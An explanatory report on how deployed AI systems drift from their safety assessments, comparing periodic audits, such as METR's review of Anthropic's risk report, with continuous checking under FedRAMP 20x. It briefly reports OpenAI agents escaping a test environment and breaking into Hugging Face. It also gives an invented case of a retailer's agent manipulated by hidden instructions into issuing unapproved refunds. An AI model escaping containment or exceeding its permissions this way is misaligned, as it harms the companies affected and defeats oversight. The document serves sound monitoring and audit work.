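# Point-in-time safety assessments and continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems

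## What an assessment covers and how a system drifts from it

A point-in-time assessment examines a system, and its conclusion holds for one date or one short period. Companies commission such assessments of the cloud accounts that hold their data, of payment systems, and of AI models and the products built on them. Continuous monitoring checks a system repeatedly while people are using it, at intervals from seconds to days, and is mostly automated. Both practices have to cope with changes to the system after the assessor has left, which the assessor's report does not cover.

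The vocabulary is unsettled, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions. The paper, which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that it used a certain amount of computing power in training. "Evaluation" is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. An assessment involves one or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party.

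A usable assessment has a claim, a scope, an assessed configuration, evidence and a date. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for the lightest kind of audit, in which auditors test a system for three weeks through its API (the interface other software uses to send it requests) and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The claim is modest and the scope is clear, but someone reading it a year later cannot tell which model the auditors tested or which filters were active, and so cannot tell whether the conclusion applies to the product now on sale. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system.

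Those conditions make up the assessed configuration, which is the exact model, settings, permissions, tools and safeguards that the assessor examined. Each safeguard that an assessor checks, such as a login rule or a limit on access, is a control. The idea of an assessed configuration is older than AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that has been formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time, and that can be changed only through a change-control procedure. Drift is any difference that builds up between the assessed configuration and the system now running. Much of it is harmless. A material change is one large enough that the earlier assessment can no longer be relied on. Brundage and colleagues concede that experts have not yet agreed on what should count as a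 material change for AI.

### The layers of a deployment

An organisation that deploys an AI agent (a model that uses tools to do things such as send email or run code) often rents the model from a provider and builds the rest of the system around it. Different people can change different parts of the system, and the deployer can see some of these changes much more easily than others.

The model version seems the easiest layer to keep fixed, because providers offer pinned versions, names that always lead to the same model. But a pinned version can be hard to tell from an alias, a name whose underlying model can change. In Anthropic's documentation, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists chat-latest, an alias for the newest model that paying ChatGPT users get; OpenAI moved it on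 24 November 2026 and intends to keep moving it. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the deployer can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or opt out, in which case the deployment stops working once Microsoft retires the model. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, describes automatic updating as the default policy, so a deployer who never opened that setting may get a new model. Pinned versions are also eventually retired. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice by email before a generally available model is withdrawn, and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal.

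A model runs on serving software, the programs that turn a request into an answer, and on the chips beneath it. When the deployer rents the model, only the provider can change this layer, and the deployer will seldom know when it does. A provider might begin serving a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, under the same name as before. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) stays the same. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints over more than four months and found signs of change at 29 of them. These changes are only suspected, because the method cannot tell a new model from new hardware and the researchers had no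 provider records to check against. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

A deployer can lose control of changes even to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model before any user speaks to it. Chauvin and colleagues recount that a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the X platform three times in 2025. People at xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

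Either the deployer or the provider can run safety filters, which block some inputs and outputs. A deployer can know about its own filters, but a provider can also loosen a threshold, swap one filter for another, or send some users to a different model at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues list all of these as seemingly modest changes that can alter the risk even when the model itself stays the same. Other changes add safeguards. With GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review. No assessment of the same product on an older model would have recorded this safeguard.

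Permissions are the rules about what a user, program or agent may do, and permission drift is change in those rules. The deployer's own administrators make these changes, so in principle someone knows about each one, but there may be nobody who knows about them all. *Why Cloud Security Requires More Than Point-in-Time Audits* (Narayan, 2026) gives ordinary examples: someone relaxes a firewall rule to make troubleshooting easier, someone turns off encryption for a test and never turns it back on, and employees accumulate access rights as they change jobs. Narayan heads the audit practice of a firm that sells audits, and gives no figures on how common these changes are. Infrastructure as code makes such changes easier to notice. Administrators declare in files how their cloud resources should look, and software creates the resources from the files. Comparing the resources with the files then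 shows what someone has since changed by hand. In July 2026 OpenAI released a tool of this kind for the projects, roles and rate limits in its customers' accounts.

An integration connects the system to an outside tool, data source or service. The deployer decides to make the connection, but whoever runs the other end can change what comes through it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) singles out servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because such a server can send new instructions to the model while the model is running. A deployer will know about edits to its own list of tools. It will probably miss an edit on a vendor's server unless it keeps a hash of each tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and regularly compares it with a hash of the current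 description. Even the deployer's own list can change within a session. OpenAI's Agents API has let developers replace an agent's tools this way since 30 October 2026, and some replacements take effect at the model's next call.

Stored memory is an unusual layer because it can change without anyone deciding to change it. The agent writes to memory as it works, so what a user tells it in April can affect an answer in May. Version numbers do not track these changes. The same survey proposes recording a hash of the agent's initial memory. This would identify the starting state, but later changes would appear only in whatever logs the deployer keeps.

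Administrators also don't control who uses a system, and deployers often know little about their users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST publication, reports views collected from more than 200 practitioners at three workshops. One participant observed that the stakes change if the users are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly. According to the paper, how to find out who the users are without collecting identifying information is an open gap.

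An assessor can write most of this down. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a machine-readable inventory for agents, with fields for the model and its version, hashes of the prompts, each tool and its permissions, memory, degree of autonomy, the actions that need human approval, what the agent's credentials can access, and its logs. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 deliberate changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program correctly identified the type of change every time. This result is encouraging for the format, but the program compared records without examining a running agent, so somebody still has to make sure that the record matches the deployment.

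### Drift in configuration and drift in behaviour

Configuration drift is a difference in versions, settings, permissions or tools, and a program can find much of it by reading the configuration. Behaviour drift is a difference in what the system does. To find it, someone has to send the system test inputs or watch its outputs.

A system's configuration can drift while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose an administrator gives an agent permission to write to a database that it has only ever read. The agent's answers do not change, so it still passes every test of those answers that it passed before. But an attacker could now use a malicious message to make the agent write to the database.

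A system's behaviour can also drift when its settings stay the same. Suppose a grocer's assistant did well on an assessor's questions about delivery times, and then a long power cut leads thousands of customers to ask whether their thawed food is safe to eat. These requests are unlike those in the assessor's tests, so the assistant's error rate may be quite different. Specialists call a change in the inputs "data drift", and Rao and colleagues list it among the things deployers find hard to detect.

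The two kinds can look alike to a deployer. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers whose products take image inputs to rerun their evaluations. A deployer that compared its own settings from before and after the fix would have found no difference, because the configuration had changed in a layer that only OpenAI could see.

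Ordinary variation makes drift harder to detect. Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, even the probabilities from which the model picks its next word fluctuated around a steady average. One cause is that a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the arithmetic. So one answer in June that differs from one answer in March is poor evidence of drift. The tester needs to take repeated samples on both dates and compare them statistically.

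### What "continuous" means

The official definitions of continuous monitoring require less than the word "continuous" suggests. NIST defines the term as "maintaining ongoing awareness to support organizational risk decisions", with no interval attached. In a bulletin, NIST (2011) explained that controls and risks are under continuous assessment if the organisation looks at them often enough to support its decisions about risk. The organisation decides how often is enough, and at the NIST workshops one participant was still asking whether continuous really means continuous.

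In practice, "continuous monitoring" covers checks repeated at very different intervals. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring runs while the agent is working and can raise an alert during the job. Chauvin and colleagues sampled hourly. DailyBench, an earlier project they mention, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company might also run a weekly scan with cloud security posture management software, which compares the settings of cloud accounts with a set of rules, and call that continuous. The interval matters because it limits what the check can find. If an administrator grants a permission on Tuesday and withdraws it on Thursday, a scan of current settings that runs every Sunday will miss it.

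### An invented example: the customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, and an assessor examines it on 1 March. The agent is pinned to version A of its model. It can look up orders and open a ticket for human staff, and it has database access only to the order table. The assessor sends it 400 messages containing hidden instructions, and none of them gets the agent to disclose another customer's order. By 1 June, only three things have changed: the retailer has moved to version B, the support team has added a tool that issues refunds, and an administrator has widened the agent's database access to include addresses and payment history so that it can process those refunds.

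| Sentence in the assessment of 1 March | On 1 June | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on model version A. | False | It runs on version B. |
| The agent cannot move money. | False | It has a refund tool. |
| The agent can read the order table and no other customer data. | False | It can also read addresses and payment history. |
| Hidden instructions do not get the agent to disclose another customer's order. | Untested | All 400 attempts were on version A. |
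| The agent's answers about returns match company policy. | Untested | Nobody has put the questions to version B. |
| The log records every action the agent takes. | Untested | Nobody has checked that refunds appear in it. |
| Customers must log in before the chat opens. | Holds | The login page is separate and unchanged. |
| Only two named managers can edit the system prompt. | Holds | The access list is unchanged. |

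The false sentences are the easiest to catch, since a program that reads the agent's settings could flag all three on the day they stopped being true. Whether version B resists hidden instructions can't be determined from the settings. It may well do better than version A, but a failure could now do more harm. In March a successful trick would have exposed an order, and in June it might pay out money. The assessment's last two sentences are still true only because the example assumes that nothing else changed, which a real retailer would have to check. An assessor could word the security finding so that it never becomes false, by stating only that none of 400 attempts succeeded on 1 March. That wording is careful, but it leaves the reader to work out whether the result still applies in June.

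One view is that the retailer should bring the assessor back at regular intervals for another in-depth examination, because only skilled people with time and access can settle the untested sentences. Another is that it should run automated checks throughout, because the false sentences could otherwise stand for months. A third is that events matter more than the calendar, so the new model or the refund tool should itself have triggered a reassessment. Brundage and colleagues would combine the three, with annual or semiannual reviews of slow-moving things such as governance, special reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. How much weight each deserves depends partly on how fast systems drift, which researchers have measured in some settings and hardly at all in others, and on how often an assessment must be repeated to keep up. It also depends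 on the validity of the assessment tool, which is how accurately its result describes the intended property and the live system. Testers can probe validity with a seeded fault, a known violation they place in a system on purpose to see whether the checker finds it.

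## The case for periodic in-depth assessment

An assessor could not check some claims in the retailer's report, such as those about hidden instructions and the completeness of the log, by reading the agent's settings. Supporters of periodic in-depth assessment think the same is true of most of the important questions about a system. Someone has to work out what could go wrong, obtain the evidence, try to break the system and decide how far to trust the people who run it. A skilled team might manage this once or twice a year. Supporters prefer a thorough answer that applies to a particular date to a shallow one that a program updates every hour.

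### How an in-depth assessment proceeds

A good example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

An assessment starts with scoping. Brundage and colleagues want a contract to define the scope and favour having auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Auditors should also be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. METR's review had a narrow scope, covering one section of Anthropic's report and leaving out the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

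On 6 March 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement. It included an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a survey of 16 staff. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic employees in a shared Slack channel. METR did not run new tests for its review, but it could draw on its earlier measurements of Opus 4.6's performance on software tasks.

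The survey was the main evidence, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR objected that someone who chose the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", could have put the chance anywhere between 0% and 50%. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought this might nudge people towards lower estimates, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that one person had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

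METR then graded the reasoning and the adequacy of the information behind each main claim, and said whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Its agreement relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. A program with the raw survey responses could have spotted the missing answer, but recognising that the question was too coarse took someone who knew what the survey was supposed to rule out.

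METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April before publishing on 8 May. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have opportunities like these to correct factual errors, provided they cannot dictate the conclusion. They think the final report should give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it. They also suggest that the lead auditor sign it, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

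### The access auditors need

How much assessors can find depends on what they are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What auditors can find | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
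| 2. Moderate | Some model internals; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | All models, logs and relevant staff, over several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
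| 4. Very high | Everything in level 3, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Some of this access is unusual. Auditors may need to test a version of the model without its safeguards to find out how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed. They may also need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how the company used its computing power. Interviews help them compare the written policy with what staff actually do. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do.

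Deeper access helps more with some audit tasks than with others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each network could access, how many queries it could make and how large the network was. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its real response. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this. The number of queries and the size of the network mattered more for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. The manipulation experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, which are far simpler than a commercial chatbot, and covered only one way of cheating. Still, the results suggest that restricting access harms audits most when the developer is hiding something.

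In practice, assessors often get much less than Brundage and colleagues recommend. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

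### What a checker would miss

An automated checker compares a system with existing rules. Companies also pay penetration testers to attack their systems. These testers look for weaknesses that no rule covers and try to chain small ones together. At the retailer, a checker might approve the refund tool and the wider database access separately, since managers authorised both. A tester might hide an instruction in a delivery note to see whether the agent will look up another customer's payment history and then issue a refund on that order.

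Design flaws can also lie outside the part that anyone thought to check. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the whole. A company might protect its public API well but store its model weights, the numbers that make up the model, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Or a company might control its flagship product well but give an internal tool much broader permissions. Automated checks of the API or the flagship product would pass in both cases.

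Weak governance is even harder to detect from a system's configuration. A company may require its safety team to approve every model before release and have a log of each approval. An auditor might have to talk to the team to learn that managers pressed it to sign before testing was finished. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies certify themselves under strong commercial pressure.

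Brundage and colleagues also note that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then fixed them. This is good evidence that outside testing is useful, but it does not show that a well-designed automated test would have missed the same problems. They want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, while still allowing loosely structured attacks by experts.

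### Design on one date and operation over a period

A visit on one date can show that a company has a sensible procedure, but not that anyone follows it. Accountants address this problem with two types of SOC 2 report. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines how a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects the systems and data it handles for its customers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains a formal assertion by the company's management and the accountant's opinion on it.

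A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a specified date. A Type II report also covers how well they operated over a period. This period is usually 6 to 12 months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a publisher of tax and accounting information, though Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* mentions periods as long as 18 months. In an example of a Type II test from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and uses the ticketing system to confirm that the company revoked their access. For other controls, the auditor may sample days and look at how staff applied the controls on those days, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* describes.

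An assessor could examine the retailer's agent in much the same way, by sampling refunds from the past six months and looking for each one in the log. This would be far better evidence than a description of how logging is supposed to work.

Type II reports rely on samples, though, and samples can miss failures. Suppose 500 people left a company during the year and it forgot to revoke access for 20 of them. An auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would miss all 20 failures about a third of the time. A Type II report also covers only past months, so a customer who reads it in June may be relying on evidence about a period that ended in December.

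### Practitioners' doubts about continuous monitoring

Practitioners at the NIST workshops described several difficulties with continuous monitoring, including its cost. They pointed to the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially for agents that work on long tasks or when a person has to review the results, and said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. Rao and colleagues also recorded a worry that organisations without enough AI experts would end up with blind spots and overconfidence.

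Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get. A monitoring team can easily count blocked messages or failed logins, but may have no measure of whether the agent gives customers bad advice. A related problem is Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If managers reward a team for fewer alerts, the team can raise the alert threshold without making the system any safer.

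One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The people who run the monitoring often work for the company it is meant to oversee, and they may decide what counts as a violation and who hears about it.

These are remarks from workshops, and NIST did not measure how common or serious the problems are. The participants were not arguing for fewer checks, and Rao and colleagues report broad agreement that monitoring after deployment is necessary. Most of the objections also apply to audits. The cheapest audit in the table costs at least $300,000, and Brundage and colleagues list Goodhart's Law among the risks of auditing. They also warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

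An outside assessor's main advantage over an internal monitor is independence, which depends on the contract. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive has said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish because they fear losing trade secrets. The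 companies also choose who carries out the reviews. Such an assessor is more independent than an employee but still has reasons to please the company.

### When the result goes stale

The most serious objection to periodic assessment is that its conclusions can be out of date before anyone reads them. METR's May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. Similarly, Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, but METR did not publish its reviews of two sections until 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had already published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

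One response is to assess systems more often. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026, but they covered different reports and different risks, so they were not four checks of the same thing. Frequent assessments are also expensive. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, four audits a year at the lowest level would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, and each could take several weeks or longer.

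Setting an expiry date is an easier remedy, and it at least lets readers know when to stop relying on a conclusion. But an assessor has to guess the right date. If the retailer's certificate had run for a year, it would still have been valid on paper when the agent received its refund tool. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also let a certificate lapse early after a material change. Another option is to word the conclusion to cover later systems. Anthropic did this in the document examined in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), arguing that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This helps only if someone checks that each new model falls within the scope.

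The best reply is that some findings stay valid for a long time. That is why Brundage and colleagues would review governance, safety culture and incident response only once or twice a year. This interval is plausible, but it is their judgement, not a measured rate, and a change of leadership or a rush to release a product could alter a company's habits within weeks. METR's criticisms of the staff survey are an example of a lasting finding. METR recommended more respondents, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, which is as useful for the next model as it was for Opus 4.6. Findings about a particular model or its tools go out of date much sooner.

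## The case for continuous automated checking

Findings about a system's settings are among the first to go out of date and the easiest for software to recheck. Supporters of continuous checking therefore want software to repeat as much of the assessment as possible every few days. The US government is trying this through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

### How a posture check works

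Cloud security posture management software repeatedly checks the settings of a cloud account. It uses a read-only credential to retrieve the current settings from the cloud provider's API, compares each one with a written rule, and records a pass or a fail. If a setting fails, the software alerts the people responsible. After they repair it, the next check shows whether the repair worked.

Suppose the retailer has a rule that no database holding customer data may accept connections from the open internet. To make the rule exact enough for a program to check, the retailer's engineers might label every database that holds customer data, then write a test that fails if a labelled database's firewall admits connections from every address. On Monday the order database passes, because its firewall admits only the retailer's own servers. On Tuesday an engineer working from home adds a line that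 admits every address, meaning to remove it later, and forgets. That night the software fetches the firewall's settings, finds the new line and records a failure, with the time and the name of the database. The team that owns the database deletes the line on Wednesday morning, and that night's check records a pass.

If the retailer uses infrastructure as code and the engineer added the line to the file, the team has to remove it from the file. Deleting it from the live firewall would help only until software next rebuilt the firewall from that file.

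The test can also pass when a database is exposed. It would skip a database that nobody had labelled, and a correct firewall offers little protection if traffic can reach the database by another route. A second test could try to connect from outside. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires both kinds of evidence and uses a firewall as its example. The cloud company first confirms that the firewall rules are in place (verification), and then that the firewall is blocking traffic (validation).

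### FedRAMP's yearly assessments and monthly reports

FedRAMP has approved cloud services since 2011. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes its older process, Rev5, from the viewpoint of an engineer who has worked under both the old and new systems. The cloud company writes a security plan, often 800 to more than 1,000 pages long. An independent assessor audits the controls in the plan, a federal agency authorises the service, and further assessments follow every year. Assessors examine certain important controls at each visit but have traditionally rotated through the others, which could go three years between checks. Between visits, companies sent FedRAMP monthly reports.

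The monthly reports were meant to provide continuous monitoring. OMB Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on managing federal information, defines the term much as NIST does, and neither definition specifies an interval. NIST Special Publication 800-137 (2011) sets out a method that requires organisations to assess even the controls that software cannot easily check.

FedRAMP concedes in *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) that its earlier guidance on continuous monitoring generally covered only catalogued software flaws, which have public CVE numbers. The retailer's open firewall would have no CVE number, because the software is working as the engineer configured it. A company could therefore have scanned for flaws every month, reported the results on time and still left the database open until an assessor happened to look. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules*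 (2026) also includes a complaint that the older system let companies leave their documents unmaintained for up to a year.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a new route to approval, FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, published that April, asserted that software could continuously carry out most of the security assessment of a simple cloud service, provided that companies no longer had to write a narrative about every control. It proposed replacing the narratives with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service achieves. Software could often check from technical settings whether such a statement was true.

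FedRAMP also argued that engineers should not have to wait for a distant audit to learn that a change was unsafe. A later FedRAMP draft, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, proposed building the checks into the tools engineers already use to release changes. FedRAMP admitted that this would create extra work for cloud companies, but expected them to find the results useful for their own business.

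FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) currently includes indicators that a company manages its configuration with automation and persistently reviews it for drift, and that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. According to FedRAMP's changelog, the programme cut the indicators from 60 to 46 in its May 2026 preview of the final rules. Companies also have to follow more than 150 other rules.

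The final rules, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, came out on 24 June. They replaced the old impact levels with classes, so that Low became Class B and Moderate became Class C. FedRAMP kept the intervals from the pilot rules, which had required automated checks at least every 7 days at Low and every 3 days at Moderate, with other checks every 3 months.

| Route | Machine-based resources, such as servers and firewalls | Other resources, such as staff procedures | Independent assessment |
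|---|---|---|---|
| 20x, Class B (Low) | Every 7 days | Every 3 months | All indicators every year |
| 20x, Class C (Moderate) | Every 3 days | Every 3 months | All indicators every year |
| Rev5, Class C | Every month | Every 3 months | Some controls every year, all within 3 years |

The checking intervals become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Continuous Monitoring 2026 Changes* attributes the timing to a June directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on how quickly federal agencies must fix vulnerabilities. For Class A, which FedRAMP describes as a pilot class, the one-month interval is only a recommendation. For Class D, the highest, FedRAMP requires monthly automated checks under Rev5 but has not yet set an interval under 20x.

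These are maximum intervals, and the draft standard urged companies to beat them "by significant margins". But the draft contained no measurements of how fast cloud services drift, so it is hard to tell whether a 3-day limit is too strict or too lax. FedRAMP separately recommends that Class C companies search for vulnerabilities every 14 days in anything likely to drift, and every month in everything else. It also recommends automatic searches of new or significantly changed resources, which would catch some problems before the next scheduled check.

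Companies now check more often, but FedRAMP has replaced their monthly submissions with a report every three months. The report covers changes to the service's security information, vulnerabilities the company has decided to accept, and incidents. The rules for FedRAMP (2026) certification require a new applicant's package to show a status that the company has checked within the previous 7 days.

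### Who checks the checker

Automated checking can fail without anyone noticing. If the retailer's checking software loses access to the cloud account, the dashboard might keep showing Monday's passes. FedRAMP therefore requires companies to treat any failure of the checking process as a vulnerability, which they must record, assess and repair as they would a flaw in the service itself. An out-of-date description of a control also counts as a vulnerability. This is an unusually strict way to handle drift, because a company can break the rules by making a harmless change and forgetting to update its records.

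Continuous checking also changes the assessor's job. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the second pilot, required assessors to examine whether the automated and human checks were effective and covered everything they were supposed to. Assessors could not rely on screenshots, copies of settings or other static output, except to judge the process that produced them. A screenshot of the retailer's firewall taken on Monday would have been out of date by Tuesday afternoon. An assessor who reads the code of the nightly test can learn what it will catch on any night, and might notice that it skips unlabelled databases.

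In the final rules, FedRAMP replaced the separate screenshot ban with a note telling assessors to review the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not "simply review documentation or screenshots". It also dropped the draft's proposal for follow-up assessments at Moderate every nine months, limited to significant changes, and settled on a yearly assessment of every indicator. So even FedRAMP, probably the most ambitious attempt at continuous checking in government, still relies on periodic assessment by people, who now spend much of their time examining the checks.

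### What the pilots found

The first pilot tested the idea on Low services from April to September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* records 26 complete submissions. The programme granted its first approvals in late July but finished reviewing only 13 submissions during the pilot, and a government shutdown then delayed the rest. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could show a service's security in "near real time", but that the submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing".

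The second pilot, for Moderate services, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first approvals on 6 March and had approved six more companies by 27 April. Reviews went faster when companies clearly defined what counted as a failure and when assessors had reviewed the code behind the checks. Assessors liked working closely with the companies but were unsure how much of each service they had to test and how deeply.

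Teuscher, who led several submissions to the first pilot, reports that the work took one or two full-time engineers, with help from AI tools and earlier audits. The engineers collected most of the evidence through APIs and replaced the long security plan with a machine-readable file. This is encouraging, but Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software, and the products had already undergone substantial security work. Teuscher also found that adapting evidence from earlier audits worked very well, which seems at odds with FedRAMP's conclusion that no participant was interested in reusing existing assessments such as SOC 2.

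The pilots show that companies can build these checks and that the government can approve services based on them. They are much weaker evidence that the services became safer. FedRAMP's accounts of the two pilots give the number of submissions and approvals, but not the number of faults that the checks found or missed. The participants were also atypical. Compliance tools and similar products were the largest category in the first pilot, and FedRAMP restricted the second mainly to companies that had passed the first, certain AI services and more compliance tools. Many participants therefore had unusual expertise in automated checking, and some had a commercial interest in its success.

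Approvals have continued since the pilots ended. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reported in July that the compliance company Vanta had reached Class C. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to reach that class through the full 20x process.

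### Checking an agent without relying on its own account

An AI agent can drift in ways that a cloud firewall cannot, since its memory changes as it works. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this. A companion report on agents includes a principle of runtime assurance, under which an agent's accumulated state and actions should keep satisfying the properties that testers confirmed before deployment, even as its inputs and surroundings change.

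The companion report divides the work among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. Developers should build memory checkpoints so that an operator can return the agent to an earlier state, and should have new information checked before it enters the agent's long-term memory. Deployers decide how much drift should trigger an intervention and how long the agent keeps its memories. Cloud platforms should isolate each session and clear it when it ends. Any of these parties, or an outside one, may run the drift detection, but it must run independently of the agent and without relying on the agent's reports about itself.

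Independent checks can catch errors that an agent doesn't recognize. Suppose a customer's message tricks the retailer's agent into storing a false note that refunds below $200 need no approval. The agent then issues these refunds without approval, and if a manager asks whether it is following the refund policy, it may sincerely say yes. A separate program that compares each refund with the approval records would find the mismatch on the first day, without needing any information about the agent's memory.

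Some of the methods Bengio and colleagues describe are less independent than this program. For instance, IBM's AGENTSAFE framework runs auxiliary agents alongside the main agent to watch it for drift. People then don't have to trust the main agent's account, but the same trick might fool an auxiliary agent built on the same model. The companion report describes several such frameworks and products but doesn't give figures for how much drift they catch. It acknowledges that the evidence behind its ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

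### What a machine cannot read

Critics of continuous checking object that it covers only what a machine can read. FedRAMP's own rules lend some support to this objection, since one of its indicators is that a company persistently reviews and demonstrates executive support for its security goals. Software could count the security meetings that executives attended, but attendance is weak evidence of support. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* explains that companies may demonstrate an indicator through automated checks, documented processes or both. FedRAMP's goal was to automate the checking of at least 80% of requirements, but the rest might well carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

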